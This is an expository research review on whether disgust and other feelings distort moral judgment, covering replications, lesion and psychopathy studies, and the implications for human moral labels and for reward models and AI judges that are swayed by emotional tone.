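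The experiments may also have provoked more than disgust. Viewers of the toilet scene may disapprove of the addict, and people working at a filthy desk may resent the experimenter. Either reaction could make later judgments harsher, so Landy and Goodwin treat 0.11 as a plausible upper limit. The two largest effects in their collection came from a bargaining game in which disgusted people more often rejected unfair offers, not from ratings of wrongness. Without the studies that used such games, the average falls to 0.08.

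### Did the critics confirm the finding?

Schnall, Haidt and colleagues argue in *Landy and Goodwin (2015) Confirmed Most of Our Findings* that the critics confirmed most of the original results but drew the wrong conclusions from them. Landy and Goodwin called their conclusions "tentative, but appropriate" in the title of their rejoinder.

Some results in the meta-analysis support Schnall's side. The average effect before correction is positive and statistically significant. Disgust also slightly increased condemnation of acts that were not moral violations (*d* = 0.21 across 13 studies), though the unpublished studies showed no significant effect. Disgusting smells and tastes had the largest effect on judgments of wrongdoing (*d* = 0.37).

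That last figure depends heavily on the founding fart spray and bitter drink experiments. The other four smell and taste studies of moral violations in Landy and Goodwin's list have overall effects between −0.18 and 0.11. The result for people who notice their bodies was harder to assess because too few studies had measured this trait for Landy and Goodwin to analyze it.

*The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments* (Johnson and colleagues, 2016) tested both points in larger experiments, with two samples totaling 1,412 people. Disgust did not make their moral judgments more severe, and sensitivity to bodily states did not change its effect. The samples were easily large enough to detect effects as large as those of the spray or the drink, but too small to reliably detect an effect of 0.11. Landy and Goodwin calculated that an experiment needs about 2,600 people to have an 80% chance of detecting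 an effect that small.

Eleven teams in the United States and Europe repeated the bitter-drink experiment with 1,137 people. *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment* (Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, 2020) reports the combined results. The effects were smaller than in the original, some were in the opposite direction, and every confidence interval included zero. In one statistical model, judgments were harsher after the bitter drink than after water, but not harsher than after punch. A separate analysis favored no effect over an effect. The teams could analyze only 142 conservatives, so their evidence about conservatives is weaker.

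A related finding has also failed to replicate. Schnall and two other colleagues had reported that people judge wrongs less severely when they feel clean, for instance after watching the toilet scene and then washing their hands. Their two experiments had 40 and 43 participants and found effects of −0.60 and −0.85. Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan repeated both experiments with 208 and 126 people in *Does Cleanliness Influence Moral Judgments?* and found effects of −0.01 and 0.01.

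The reply is therefore right that the meta-analysis found a small positive average effect, but later experiments weakened the two best reasons to expect a larger effect under the right conditions. Schnall's laboratory still says on the University of Cambridge's *Emotions and Morality* page that other researchers have replicated and extended the finding. Some have, but most of the larger direct tests failed to replicate it.

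Some experiments also raise the question of whether disgust has any special role. In *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, people judged moral violations with a hand in imitation vomit, painfully cold water or neutral water. The cold water produced the harshest judgments. In *Moral judgment modulation by disgust is bi-directionally moderated by individual sensitivity* (2014), Ong, Mullette-Gillman and colleagues flashed disgusted faces too briefly for people to notice. On average, people then became more accepting, rather than more critical, of killing one person to save several. But the samples had only 21 to 27 people each.

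The most recent odor experiment gives a similarly weak result. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scents of right and wrong*, had 36 Chinese undergraduates judge the same acts in three laboratory sessions, two weeks apart, while smelling fish, strawberry or plain water. The fish smell disgusted 28 of them. The students judged cruel acts, such as stepping on a kitten's tail, more harshly with the fish smell than with the strawberry smell (*d* = 0.41). But the difference between fish and water was only 0.12 and not statistically significant, so some of the difference between fish and strawberry may come from strawberry making people more lenient. Odor did not significantly affect judgments of unclean acts, such as drinking urine, although many theorists expect disgust to matter most for these acts.

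Li and colleagues also tested 93 preschoolers. Four-year-olds judged both kinds of act more harshly with the fish smell than with water, but three- and five-year-olds did not. The effect appeared in only one age group, which had 28 children, so it could easily be due to chance.

### Disgust at the act itself

All of these experiments concern incidental disgust. Even if a smell barely changes what people think of bribery, their disgust at the bribery itself may still influence their judgment, or at least reveal it. Landy and Goodwin acknowledge this, and note that unmeasured emotions such as anger could explain most of the effect.

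Research on integral affect, the emotion an act itself provokes, suggests that anger is a better guide to moral judgment than disgust. *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality* reports a study in which 400 people each read one of 40 scenarios, rated how happy, disgusted, angry, sad and scared it made them, and rated how morally good or bad the act was. Anger tracked the moral ratings more closely than disgust did, and the link between disgust and those ratings largely vanished once the researchers separated out signs of disease, such as contact with bodily waste. A score that records only how unpleasant a rater feels would not distinguish anger from disgust.

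Perceived harm can predict moral judgments better than disgust does. Landy and Goodwin describe a study by Edward Royzman and colleagues in which people read dilemmas where a character could prevent serious harm only by committing incest. People's judgments of what was right depended more on which choice they expected to do the least harm than on whether they felt more disgust or more sympathy. In another of Royzman's studies, people judged someone who spat into a napkin at a dinner party. Their beliefs about whether the spitting negatively affected anyone predicted their verdicts better than their disgust did. Haidt's interviews about harmless offenses had suggested the opposite, so the better predictor may depend on the act and on how researchers ask about harm.

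People can also feel disgust toward the person they are judging. In 2024, Laurent and Li reported four experiments on how people judge adults with disgusting habits. When such adults did something wrong, participants considered them more immoral, even if the wrong had nothing to do with bodily purity. Participants also gave them less credit for helping others. A rater might similarly judge a user's conduct more harshly if the user has mentioned not washing for a week. Because that disgust comes from the text rather than the rater's passing mood, it would probably recur with other raters.

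### People who are easily disgusted

Psychologists use questionnaires to measure how easily a person is disgusted, a lasting trait called disgust sensitivity. *Specificity Versus Generality* (Donner, Azaad and colleagues, 2023) combined 512 estimates of its correlation with moral judgment, covering 72,443 people. The average correlation was 0.23, so people who are more easily disgusted tend to judge acts more harshly. The correlation was stronger for sexual disgust, and it varied with the kind of moral violation.

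A correlation of 0.23 corresponds to about 5% of the variation in moral severity, while incidental disgust explains 0.3% even on the uncorrected estimate. The correlation compares different people, so it doesn't show what would happen if one of them became more disgusted. The larger figure is therefore not evidence that disgust affects moral judgment but the experiments produced too little of it.

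Landy and Goodwin offer two other explanations for the correlation. People often encounter disgusting things because somebody has broken a rule, for example by not cleaning up after a dog. Someone with strict moral standards may notice such lapses more and therefore feel disgust more often, in which case the strictness causes the disgust. Or a third characteristic may affect both strictness and disgust. Political conservatives tend to be more easily disgusted and, under some conditions, more punitive, so politics could produce the correlation even if disgust had no effect on judgment. Strohminger points out that there is very little evidence that an emotional trait and a momentary emotion have comparable effects on moral judgment.

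### What this means for moral labels

None of these participants labeled chatbot replies, so any conclusion about reward data is an inference. Suppose raters mark conduct as either wrong or acceptable, and half of them would normally call a borderline act wrong. Suppose also that one rater in five is disgusted by something irrelevant, which makes their judgments 0.11 standard deviations harsher. If severity follows a bell curve, about 54% of the disgusted raters will call the act wrong, raising the share among all raters from 50% to about 51%. Clear cases will change even less, because hardly any raters are close to the line between wrong and acceptable.

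Comparisons between two replies should be even less affected by induced disgust, since they depend only on the difference between the two scores. A bad smell would change that difference only if it lowered one score more than the other, and the disgust experiments did not test whether it does.

Temporary disgust can still cause a systematic error if it coincides with particular content. If a developer always sends raters questions about sex immediately after a batch of gory images, any leftover disgust would affect ratings on that topic every time. Shuffling the tasks would spread the effect across topics.

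The makeup of the pool is a bigger concern. If all the raters were one standard deviation above average in disgust sensitivity, then given a correlation of 0.23, we would expect about 59% of them to call the borderline act wrong, compared with 50% of an average pool. Their labels would be harsher whether or not disgust causes their severity, and a reward model fitted to those labels would learn the harsher standard.

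A harsher standard could help in the debt case by making raters more likely to prefer the candid reply. But if a user asks whether an unusual sexual practice between consenting adults is wrong, the same standard could lead raters to prefer a reply that shames the user over something harmless.

The disgust experiments provide much less evidence about other states. A rater who is exhausted or sad, or who feels sorry for the user, may respond differently from one who smells fish.

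## Can strong feeling and moral judgment come apart?

The disgust experiments induced disgust from a source unrelated to the act being judged and tested whether moral verdicts changed. Psychologists have also studied people who feel little about acts that horrify others, and acts that people find upsetting but not wrong. A dissociation is a case where feeling changes while moral judgment does not, or the reverse. A reward computed from feelings would probably be wrong for the kinds of conduct where dissociations occur.

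| | Judged wrong | Judged not wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Strong feeling | Abandoning a baby to escape the work of raising it | Firing a fake gun at someone who knows it is fake |
| Weak feeling | The same abandonment, as judged by patients who feel little guilt or empathy; cheating on taxes | Taking the bus instead of the train |

### Patients who feel less

People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low behind the forehead and near the midline, often keep their intelligence but lose much of their compassion, shame and guilt. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, tested six patients who had suffered such damage as adults, two from tumors and four from burst aneurysms. A neuropsychologist who did not know the hypotheses rated five of the six as severely impaired in empathy, embarrassment and guilt.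 All six also had abnormally weak skin responses to emotionally charged pictures.

The patients, twelve healthy people and twelve people with damage elsewhere in the brain answered questions about 50 imaginary situations. Eighteen of the situations had nothing to do with morality. Eleven were "impersonal" dilemmas, such as diverting the runaway trolley, and 21 were "personal" ones, such as pushing the man off the footbridge. Ten other healthy people rated the emotional force of the actions from 1 to 7. The impersonal actions averaged 3.0 and the personal ones 5.9.

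The patients answered the impersonal dilemmas much as everybody else did. They also rejected all eight of the personal actions that the comparison groups rejected almost unanimously, including abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. On the other 13 personal dilemmas, such as whether to smother a baby to save several people, the odds of a patient saying yes were 4.7 times those of a healthy participant. If a healthy participant had a 30% chance of saying yes, a patient would have about a 67% chance. Because there were only six patients, the true odds ratio could be much smaller or larger.

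Koenigs and colleagues conclude that emotion is necessary for normal judgments on this narrow set of dilemmas. They suggest that in other cases the patients rely on explicit rules they still know, such as rules against harming people and in favor of saving as many as possible. These rules agree about abandoning a baby, but they conflict when smothering one would save other people.

The healthy volunteers' ratings show another limit of using feelings as a guide. The actions that everyone rejected had about the same emotional force as the ones that divided people, so a score for strength of feeling alone could not have distinguished clear wrongs from hard choices.

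The experiment is weaker evidence about judgments of wrongness than the paper's title suggests, because the question was "Would you … in order to …?" A patient could think it wrong to smother a baby and still be willing to do it.

These patients also judge some other conduct abnormally. According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, a review of lesion studies, they tend to judge by outcomes and neglect intentions, so they have unusual views about accidents and failed attempts to harm someone.

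Other studies support a link between feeling and the refusal to sacrifice one person for several. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* describes research in which healthy people with stronger skin responses to such dilemmas endorsed harm less often, while patients with ventromedial damage endorsed it without showing that response. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) reports that, by contrast, patients with damage to the hippocampus, a region important for memory, showed more emotional arousal than healthy people and approved of the sacrifice less often.

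In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Patients with ventromedial damage reject unfair offers more often than other people, even though it costs them money, so the damage does not simply replace emotion with calculation. *The role of social cognition in decision making* treats this behavior as a contradiction that altered emotional responsiveness cannot easily explain. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the damage weakens both concern for others and control over anger, and that an insulting offer provokes anger while a story about strangers does not. If they are right, someone can have too little guilt and too much anger at the same time, so a single measure of emotionality would describe that person badly.

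All six patients were injured as adults. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* cites research in which brain damage earlier in life led to milder cognitive problems but more severe problems with social and moral reasoning. It also describes two people, injured in early childhood, who lacked empathy and behaved amorally. Perhaps people need feelings more to learn what is wrong than to recognize it later, as Cushman's and Crockett's learning theories suggest.

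Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex may change how people behave even when their moral judgments stay the same. *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation* reports on 25 patients with this damage who chose between resting and exerting effort to earn rewards for themselves or for another person. When the reward went to someone else, they exerted less force than healthy people and patients with brain damage elsewhere.

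### Psychopathy and knowing right from wrong

Psychopathy involves a lack of empathy and guilt. If moral judgment depends on those feelings, psychopaths should have trouble telling right from wrong. The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley thought they did, and compared their condition to colorblindness. He thought a psychopath could repeat the words for good and evil without understanding what they meant.

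In 1995, the psychologist Robert Blair tested psychopaths on a task designed for children. Children as young as three say that talking in class is acceptable if the teacher allows it, but that hitting is wrong whatever the teacher says. Blair expected psychopaths to treat moral rules like classroom rules. Instead, the philosopher Neil Levy explains in *Psychopaths and blame* (2014), they tended to say that even breaking conventions was wrong regardless of permission. On one popular account, psychopaths cannot tell moral rules from conventions because they do not empathize with victims, and so do not see suffering as a reason that holds whatever an authority says.

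In *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, Sackris argues that this famous result rests on very little evidence. Blair tested ten psychopaths, all white men held at a treatment facility, and only six failed to draw the distinction. Men held there may have wanted to seem especially moral. Later attempts to reproduce the result failed.

One of those attempts, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl's *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), was designed to make such strategic answers harder. It gave 109 incarcerated offenders a version of the task that forced them to choose between the two categories. The offenders' total psychopathy scores did not predict their performance, although IQ and some components of psychopathy did.

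The psychopaths' feelings do seem to have been unusual. Sackris describes a 1997 study in which Blair and three colleagues measured the skin responses of 18 psychopathic men. The men reacted less than other prisoners to pictures of crying faces, but just as much to threatening pictures, such as a shark's mouth. Together with the later results on moral rules, this suggests that people can feel little when they see another person's distress and still know which acts are wrong.

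*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with willingness to sacrifice one person to save several, accounting for less than 3% of the variation. It correlated at 0.10 with less mature moral reasoning, which was not statistically significant in the detailed analysis. Across both kinds of test, the average correlation was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones. For personal dilemmas alone, where a lack of feeling ought to matter most, the correlation was only 0.06.

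Coldheartedness in particular seems to predict little about how people judge moral dilemmas. In *An examination of psychopathy's relationship with two indices of moral judgment* (2017), Marshall, Watts and two colleagues gave 191 undergraduates personal and impersonal dilemmas. Coldheartedness had correlations of 0.01 and 0.08 with choosing to sacrifice someone, neither significant. Only an impulsive and self-defeating lifestyle correlated significantly, at 0.15. But undergraduates are rarely as psychopathic as offenders, so a stronger relationship may not show up in this sample.

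Perhaps the dilemmas fail to detect the problem. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that they test abstract principles, which people can apply without feeling anything for a victim. When the researchers asked separately about frightening people and physically hurting them, psychopathic traits affected mainly the judgments about causing fear. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) compared 20 psychopathic offenders with 25 others and found that the psychopaths differed specifically in judging accidents more permissible. Accidents involve no bad intention to condemn, so someone who feels little for the victim has less reason to object.

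The wording of the question also matters. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* found that psychopathic traits were related to what people said they would do, but not to what they called acceptable. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an online study that asked some participants whether they personally found an action acceptable, and others whether society would. The results suggest that people with more psychopathic traits differ both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's.

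On this evidence, people with little guilt or empathy can usually still tell which acts others condemn. They are more likely to have trouble giving weight to a victim's fear or caring enough to behave differently.

### Acts that feel wrong but may not be

*Simulating Murder* (Cushman, Gray and colleagues, 2012) found that pretend violence with fake guns made people's blood vessels constrict. The experiment did not measure whether participants thought the actions were wrong, but they presumably considered them acceptable, since they agreed to perform them. This aversive reaction was still related to moral judgment, since participants whose blood vessels constricted more were less willing to endorse harm in a moral dilemma.

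Miller and Cushman (2013) argue in *Aversive for Me, Wrong for You* that people condemn harmful acts by others partly because they would hate to do such things themselves. If so, a strong aversion could make acceptable conduct seem wrong. For example, many people could not bring themselves to put down a sick pet, but vets do it for good reasons.

Researchers study moral dumbfounding, in which people keep condemning an act after running out of reasons, to learn whether disgust can produce a moral verdict by itself. In an unpublished study from 2000, Haidt and two colleagues told people about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who have consensual, protected sex with no apparent bad consequences. At first, 80% of participants said this was not OK. An interviewer then challenged their reasons, for instance by pointing out that the story ruled out a pregnancy. By the end, 68% still would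 not call it OK, and some admitted they could not explain why. Haidt took this as evidence that their verdicts came from a feeling.

The other 32% ended up calling the act OK. If they still found it repulsive, they had a strong feeling without condemning the act, but the percentages do not measure how they felt.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, reply that most participants did have reasons, because they did not believe the act was harmless or they held a general principle against it. Only 14 of the 53 people they tested had no such reason. Three of those 14 disapproved, and only one kept disapproving while admitting they had no reason.

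Gray and colleagues similarly object that Haidt's team dismissed every answer that mentioned harm because the team had designed the act to be harmless. Incest nearly always does harm in real life, and people can still sense harm after a storyteller assures them there is none, just as they can fear flying while knowing that it is safer than driving. Beliefs about harm also vary between cultures. Some Brahmins in India condemn a son who eats chicken after his father's funeral because they believe that this dooms the father to eternal suffering, though an outsider may see only a harmless breach of ritual.

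Participants may also have taken "not OK" to mean that society disapproves, in which case some of the 68% were reporting a social norm rather than their own view.

Haidt's side can reasonably reply that people may find harm in the story because they already feel that the act is wrong. Haidt and Fredrik Bjorklund also reported that a distracting mental task increased dumbfounding without changing people's verdicts. If the verdicts had depended on working out reasons, the distraction should have affected them too.

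Uhlmann and Zhu suggest that people may be judging the person's character as well as the act. Their participants were more often dumbfounded about a harmless but offensive act than about a harmful one, but they had much less trouble justifying their opinion of the character of someone who would commit the offensive act.

Royzman's result depends on a small number of people, but it shows that researchers can't assume participants see an act as harmless just because the experimenter described it that way. Raters' revulsion at Julie and Mark would produce a low affective reward under either account. If Royzman is right, that reward would partly reflect an expectation of harm, which may be correct in real cases, whereas if Haidt is right, it could reflect revulsion alone.

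### Wrongs that people barely feel

Of these studies, the impersonal dilemmas in the experiment by Koenigs and colleagues come closest to moral judgment without strong feeling. *Comparing and Contrasting* gives tax fraud as an example of a wrong that patients with ventromedial damage usually judge normally. Tax fraud costs other taxpayers very little each, so there is no particular victim to feel sorry for.

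Experiments on charity suggest that people feel more for one named victim than for many anonymous ones. In a 2007 study, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic paid people five dollars for an unrelated survey, then invited them to donate some of it to fight hunger in Africa. Those who read about one seven-year-old girl gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. Those who read both gave $1.43, so adding the statistics seemed to weaken the effect of the girl's story.

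Later studies have found little support for this identifiable-victim effect. A 2016 meta-analysis by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. In 2023, Maximilian Maier and two colleagues repeated parts of the 2007 research with about 1,000 people and found no effect. But they used hypothetical donations, which may arouse less feeling than giving real money.

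Related surveys test whether people respond to the size of a problem. In 1993, William Desvousges and colleagues asked how much people would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from dying in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Critics noted that the survey also described all three numbers as small percentages of the bird population, which may have made them seem alike. Richard Carson's 1997 review found that in most such surveys, people were willing to pay more for larger benefits. Even then, the payments did not necessarily rise in proportion to the size of the benefit.

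None of these studies measured whether people thought anyone had done wrong. A person might give nothing to distant strangers and still think it would be terrible to starve them. Loran Nordgren and Mary-Hunter McDonnell came closer in 2011, reporting that people judged a fraud less severe, and recommended less punishment, when it had thirty victims rather than three. If weak feeling for a large group also weakens condemnation, a developer cannot correct the error in moral labels merely by asking raters for a verdict instead of a feeling.

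### Which emotion is it?

The type of feeling can be informative, as well as its strength. People typically feel anger at someone else's unfair or harmful conduct and guilt about their own. They feel compassion in response to suffering, whoever caused it, and disgust in response to contamination.

In the debt case, suppose the partner is angry about the deception, the user feels guilty about it and a rater feels compassion for the user. Each emotion might score −3 on a valence scale from −5 to 5. The anger and guilt suggest that the concealment was wrong, while the compassion may lead the rater to prefer the excusing reply. The scores alone do not show this difference.

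Psychologists have had trouble matching emotions to particular kinds of wrong. In 1999, Paul Rozin and colleagues proposed that people feel anger at violations of autonomy, contempt at violations of duties to a community, and disgust at violations of purity. Strohminger finds no clear pattern in the experiments that induced emotions to test such ideas. In one, disgust affected purity judgments in particular. In another, it affected other moral judgments but not those about purity, and a third found no difference between kinds of wrong. Inducing emotions with something unrelated to the act may be a poor way to find out what people feel about the act itself.

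Researchers disagree about whether "moral disgust" is a distinct emotion. Joshua Tybur and colleagues propose that it leads people to avoid those who break norms. Hanah Chapman and Adam Anderson found that easily disgusted people judged wrongs more harshly, even when nothing physically disgusting was involved, and that a tendency toward anger or anxiety did not explain this.

Landy and Piazza, in *Re-evaluating Moral Disgust*, object that Chapman and Anderson compared disgust and anger unfairly, because they measured disgust with specific situations, such as touching a dead body, but anger with general statements, such as "I am quick tempered." Landy and Piazza asked 202 people how strongly they would feel several emotions in the same seven unpleasant situations, such as finding mold on old leftovers. They then correlated these answers with how wrong the same people considered various acts,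 including pushing someone to the ground, breaking a school's dress code and eating junk food.

| Tendency to feel | Moral wrongs | Breaches of convention | Imprudent acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disgusted | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Irritated | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Angry | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Negative in general | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

Landy and Piazza found that easily disgusted people were about as harsh on imprudence as on moral wrongs. In further studies, these people also rated others as less competent and made more extreme aesthetic judgments. Landy and Piazza conclude that people who feel things strongly make stronger evaluations in general, and that disgust has no special role in moral judgment.

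The table supports the first conclusion better than the second, because disgust was still the best predictor for moral wrongs. Landy and Piazza acknowledge this advantage but did not clearly find it again in a later study. They also measured anger at things like moldy leftovers, which is quite different from anger at a betrayal. Their weak result for anger is therefore compatible with the 400-person study, in which anger at the act itself tracked moral ratings better than disgust did.

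### Where a reward based on feelings would fail

Suppose a developer trains a reward model to give a reply a lower score the more raters are upset by the conduct it recommends. None of these studies tested such a model, but they suggest it would make different errors depending on how feeling and moral judgment combine.

| Feeling and judgment | Predicted error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strong feeling, wrong | Usually a low score, as it should be, but little difference between a plain wrong and a hard choice | Abandoning a baby, compared with smothering one to save others |
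| Strong feeling, not wrong | False alarm: the reply loses reward for acceptable conduct | Advice to put down a suffering pet |
| Weak feeling, wrong | Miss: the reply keeps its reward despite the harm | Advice to add a hidden dollar to 100,000 customers' bills |
| Weak feeling, not wrong | Usually none, but the score cannot distinguish harmless conduct from a wrong that nobody feels | Advice to take the bus |

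A reward based on raters' distress could be far off for a billing scheme that takes $100,000 through hidden one-dollar charges. On a scale from 0 to 10, raters might report a distress of 1 for the scheme and 7 for stealing $1,000 from an elderly neighbor. If the reward is the negative of the distress rating, the scheme would score six points higher than the theft, even though it takes 100 times as much money.

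A proxy can miss such cases even if its average accuracy is good. Imagine 100 recommended acts, of which 45 are upsetting and wrong, 5 are upsetting but acceptable, 40 are acceptable and arouse little feeling, and 10 are wrong but arouse little feeling. A developer who treats every upsetting act as wrong and every other act as acceptable will classify 85 correctly. But 10 of the 50 acts classified as acceptable will be wrong, and measuring raters' distress more precisely may not help find them. To judge the billing scheme, the developer would have to count the customers and add up their losses.

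## Do reward models and AI judges mistake emotional tone for moral quality?

During training, a reward model or an AI judge (a language model prompted to grade or compare replies) usually scores a chatbot's replies, rather than a person. Both learn from text and choices that people produced, so they may repeat people's errors in judging moral quality from emotion. The warmth or coldness of a reply could mislead them, and so could the shame, pride or anger of a narrator whose story the reply responds to. Most research on the tone of replies measures their general quality, while research on narrators tests moral judgments directly.

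### Which words score highest?

Christian and colleagues asked ten open reward models to score answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They tried every token (a word or fragment that a language model processes as a unit) in each model's vocabulary, about 128,000 for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma. One small Gemma-based model scored words like "love", "felicity" and "wonder" highest and words about rape and murder lowest. A Llama-based model from the same developer scored "freedom" highest, and most of its lowest-scoring tokens were fragments of computer code.

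When the models were asked to score answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, words with more positive sentiment scored higher. In eight of the ten models, an equal step in sentiment also changed the score more among positive words than among negative ones. Neither result is a mistake in itself, since the greatest thing ever ought to be something good. When the question was about the worst thing ever, negative words scored higher. On average, sentiment then changed the score more among negative words, though only five of the ten models showed this second effect. A model that rewarded positivity alone would have kept favoring "love", so these scores depend on the question as well as the tone.

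However, the ranking for one question was not the reverse of the ranking for the other. Many tokens scored badly on both, while noncommittal answers such as "depends" scored well on both. In an optimization search for longer answers, replies that called the question subjective scored especially well for "worst thing ever". Christian and colleagues suggest that reward models may avoid negative sentiment even where it is appropriate. They also point out that raters choose the better of two replies, never the worse, which may make reward models more sensitive to differences among good answers than among bad ones.

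They then compared the models with people, using a website called EloEverything where 12,515 users had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average tau between a reward model and the human ranking was 0.29, which, ignoring ties, means they agreed on about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. Tau was 0.19 among the 100 items that people ranked highest. Among the 100 they ranked lowest, it was only 0.08, which means agreement on about 54% of pairs. People ranked the Holocaust last, but most of the models ranked it considerably higher.

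The website's users were not a representative sample, and "Which do you rank higher?" is not a moral question. The users ranked "Universe" first, for example, while the models favored emotional concepts such as "unconditional love". But weak agreement about the worst items is a concern, because moral evaluation often requires distinguishing something bad from something much worse.

The models also gave low scores to the names of some groups of people. Humans ranked "Black people" about 203rd of some 7,500 items, but its average rank among the models was 6,591. The Llama-based model gave "Homosexuals" one of its lowest scores as an answer to what the greatest thing ever is. Christian and colleagues suspect that such names appear disproportionately in the unsafe or rejected replies that reward models learn from, a problem already known from hate-speech detectors.

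One result suggests that the low scores may reflect avoidance of these words rather than contempt. In the search for short phrases, answers containing "Jews" scored among the lowest both when the question asked for the greatest thing ever and when it asked for the worst. A low score is right for an answer that names Jews as the worst thing ever. But a reward model that penalizes the word whatever the question could teach a chatbot to avoid mentioning Jews, even when a user needs advice about antisemitism.

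### Values from before the preference data

Sentiment cannot explain why one reward model favors "love" and another favors "freedom", since both words are positive. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) traces the difference to the language models that developers build reward models from. The study used 54 versions of a question and lists of words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success", or communion, such as "friends". When the question was positive, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Llama-based models also ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models did so for words about care, loyalty and sanctity.

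The same preference for agency or communion words appeared in the original language models. To compare two of them, the researchers reversed the formula for ideal reward training. From a response's probability before training ($\pi_1$) and after it ($\pi_2$), they worked out the reward that would have produced the change:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x).$$

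Here $c(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt, so it does not affect the ranking. The formula works even if nobody trained $\pi_2$ from $\pi_1$. But it can give huge scores to junk tokens that neither model would produce, so the researchers multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. If one model gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the other 0.6, the weighted score is $0.4 \times \log 3$, or about 0.44. A junk token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million scores less than 0.00001, although its ratio is far larger. In all 21 comparisons between a Gemma and a Llama model, the implied reward for turning the Gemma model into the Llama model was higher for "freedom" than for "love".

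Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using identical preference data and settings. The gap between the models narrowed during the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. Mitigating it took roughly 100,000 or more preference pairs, and when they added a third family, Qwen, a gap remained after 100,000. Two developers could therefore buy the same labels and end up with reward models that weigh values differently. Rankings of single words do not show which reply about the hidden debt either model would favor, since concern for a relationship could support honesty or keeping the peace.

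### Can a cheerful bad answer win?

A correlation between sentiment and reward could arise simply because good replies tend to be pleasant. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, tried to separate the two by dividing the features of a text into target features, which a developer wants to reward, and spoiler features, which training rewards by accident. They had GPT-4 label 160,800 pairs of conversations from Anthropic's public preference data for 19 features. Helpfulness and harmlessness were the targets, and the 17 spoilers included eloquence and positive sentiment. They then fitted the equation

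$$r(t) = \alpha_i + \sum_{\tau} \beta_\tau\, t(\tau) + \varepsilon,$$

where $t(\tau)$ is 1 if text $t$ has feature $\tau$ and 0 if it does not, $\alpha_i$ is a baseline for the prompt, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error. The coefficient $\beta_\tau$, which they call the feature imprint, is the difference in reward between texts with and without the feature when the other labeled features are the same.

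In the reward model they studied, the imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09 after training on these data, while that of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training mostly taught the model to reward what its developers wanted, though sentiment was still one of the five strongest influences on its scores. In 26% of pairs, the trained model gave the higher score to the reply that people had rejected. Some of these disagreements may be errors in the human labels, since GPT-4 agreed with the human choice in only 34% of the pairs that the model got wrong both before and after training.

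To test tone more directly, Revel and colleagues had another language model rewrite about 1% of the pairs in a different style while keeping their meaning. Among the features they tracked, only changes in sentiment significantly predicted new errors. The odds of an error rose 13% when the better reply became less positive and 12% when the worse reply became more positive. Either change would raise a 10% chance of error to about 11%. The reward model was small and is now old, so these figures may not apply to others.

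The method also lets the developer decide what counts as a spoiler. Warmth might be a target for a chatbot that talks to grieving people. In the debt case, warmth improves the candid reply but should not make up for a false verdict in the excusing reply.

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sets tone against quality more forcefully. The researchers took pairs in which people had preferred one reply, removed any emotional tone from the better reply and added some to the worse one. In their example, "Regrettably, 0.9 is greater than 0.11" competes with an excited announcement that 0.11 is greater. After these changes, each of seven reward models got wrong between 4.7% and 14.9% of the choices it had originally got right. For 11 language models that gave their judgments in words, the range was 3.0% to 51.4%, with the worst result coming from a small model trained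 specifically as a judge.

Some other changes affected the reward models much more than tone did. Attractive formatting overturned 20% to 50% of their correct choices, and putting a statement such as "I am black" before the better reply overturned 18% to 55%. The effect of these statements might reflect the devaluation of group names that Christian and colleagues found, but some of the penalty may be for irrelevance, because such a statement is an odd way for a chatbot to begin an answer.

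These tests concern the quality of ordinary answers. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, report more encouraging results on moral conduct. They gave five leading reward models short stories with two possible continuations, one in which the character follows a social norm and one in which the character breaks it. The models were not given the norm, but they scored the norm-following continuation higher in 88% to 95% of cases.

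This shows that reward models can usually recognize decent behavior, but not that they can do so independently of tone. Each continuation describes an action and its consequence, and breaking a norm probably leads to an unpleasant consequence more often than following one. A model that scored happy endings higher might therefore do quite well. Another of their tests comes from a benchmark called ETHICS, whose utilitarianism section treats the more pleasant of two situations as the correct answer, so a model that rewarded pleasantness would be right by definition.

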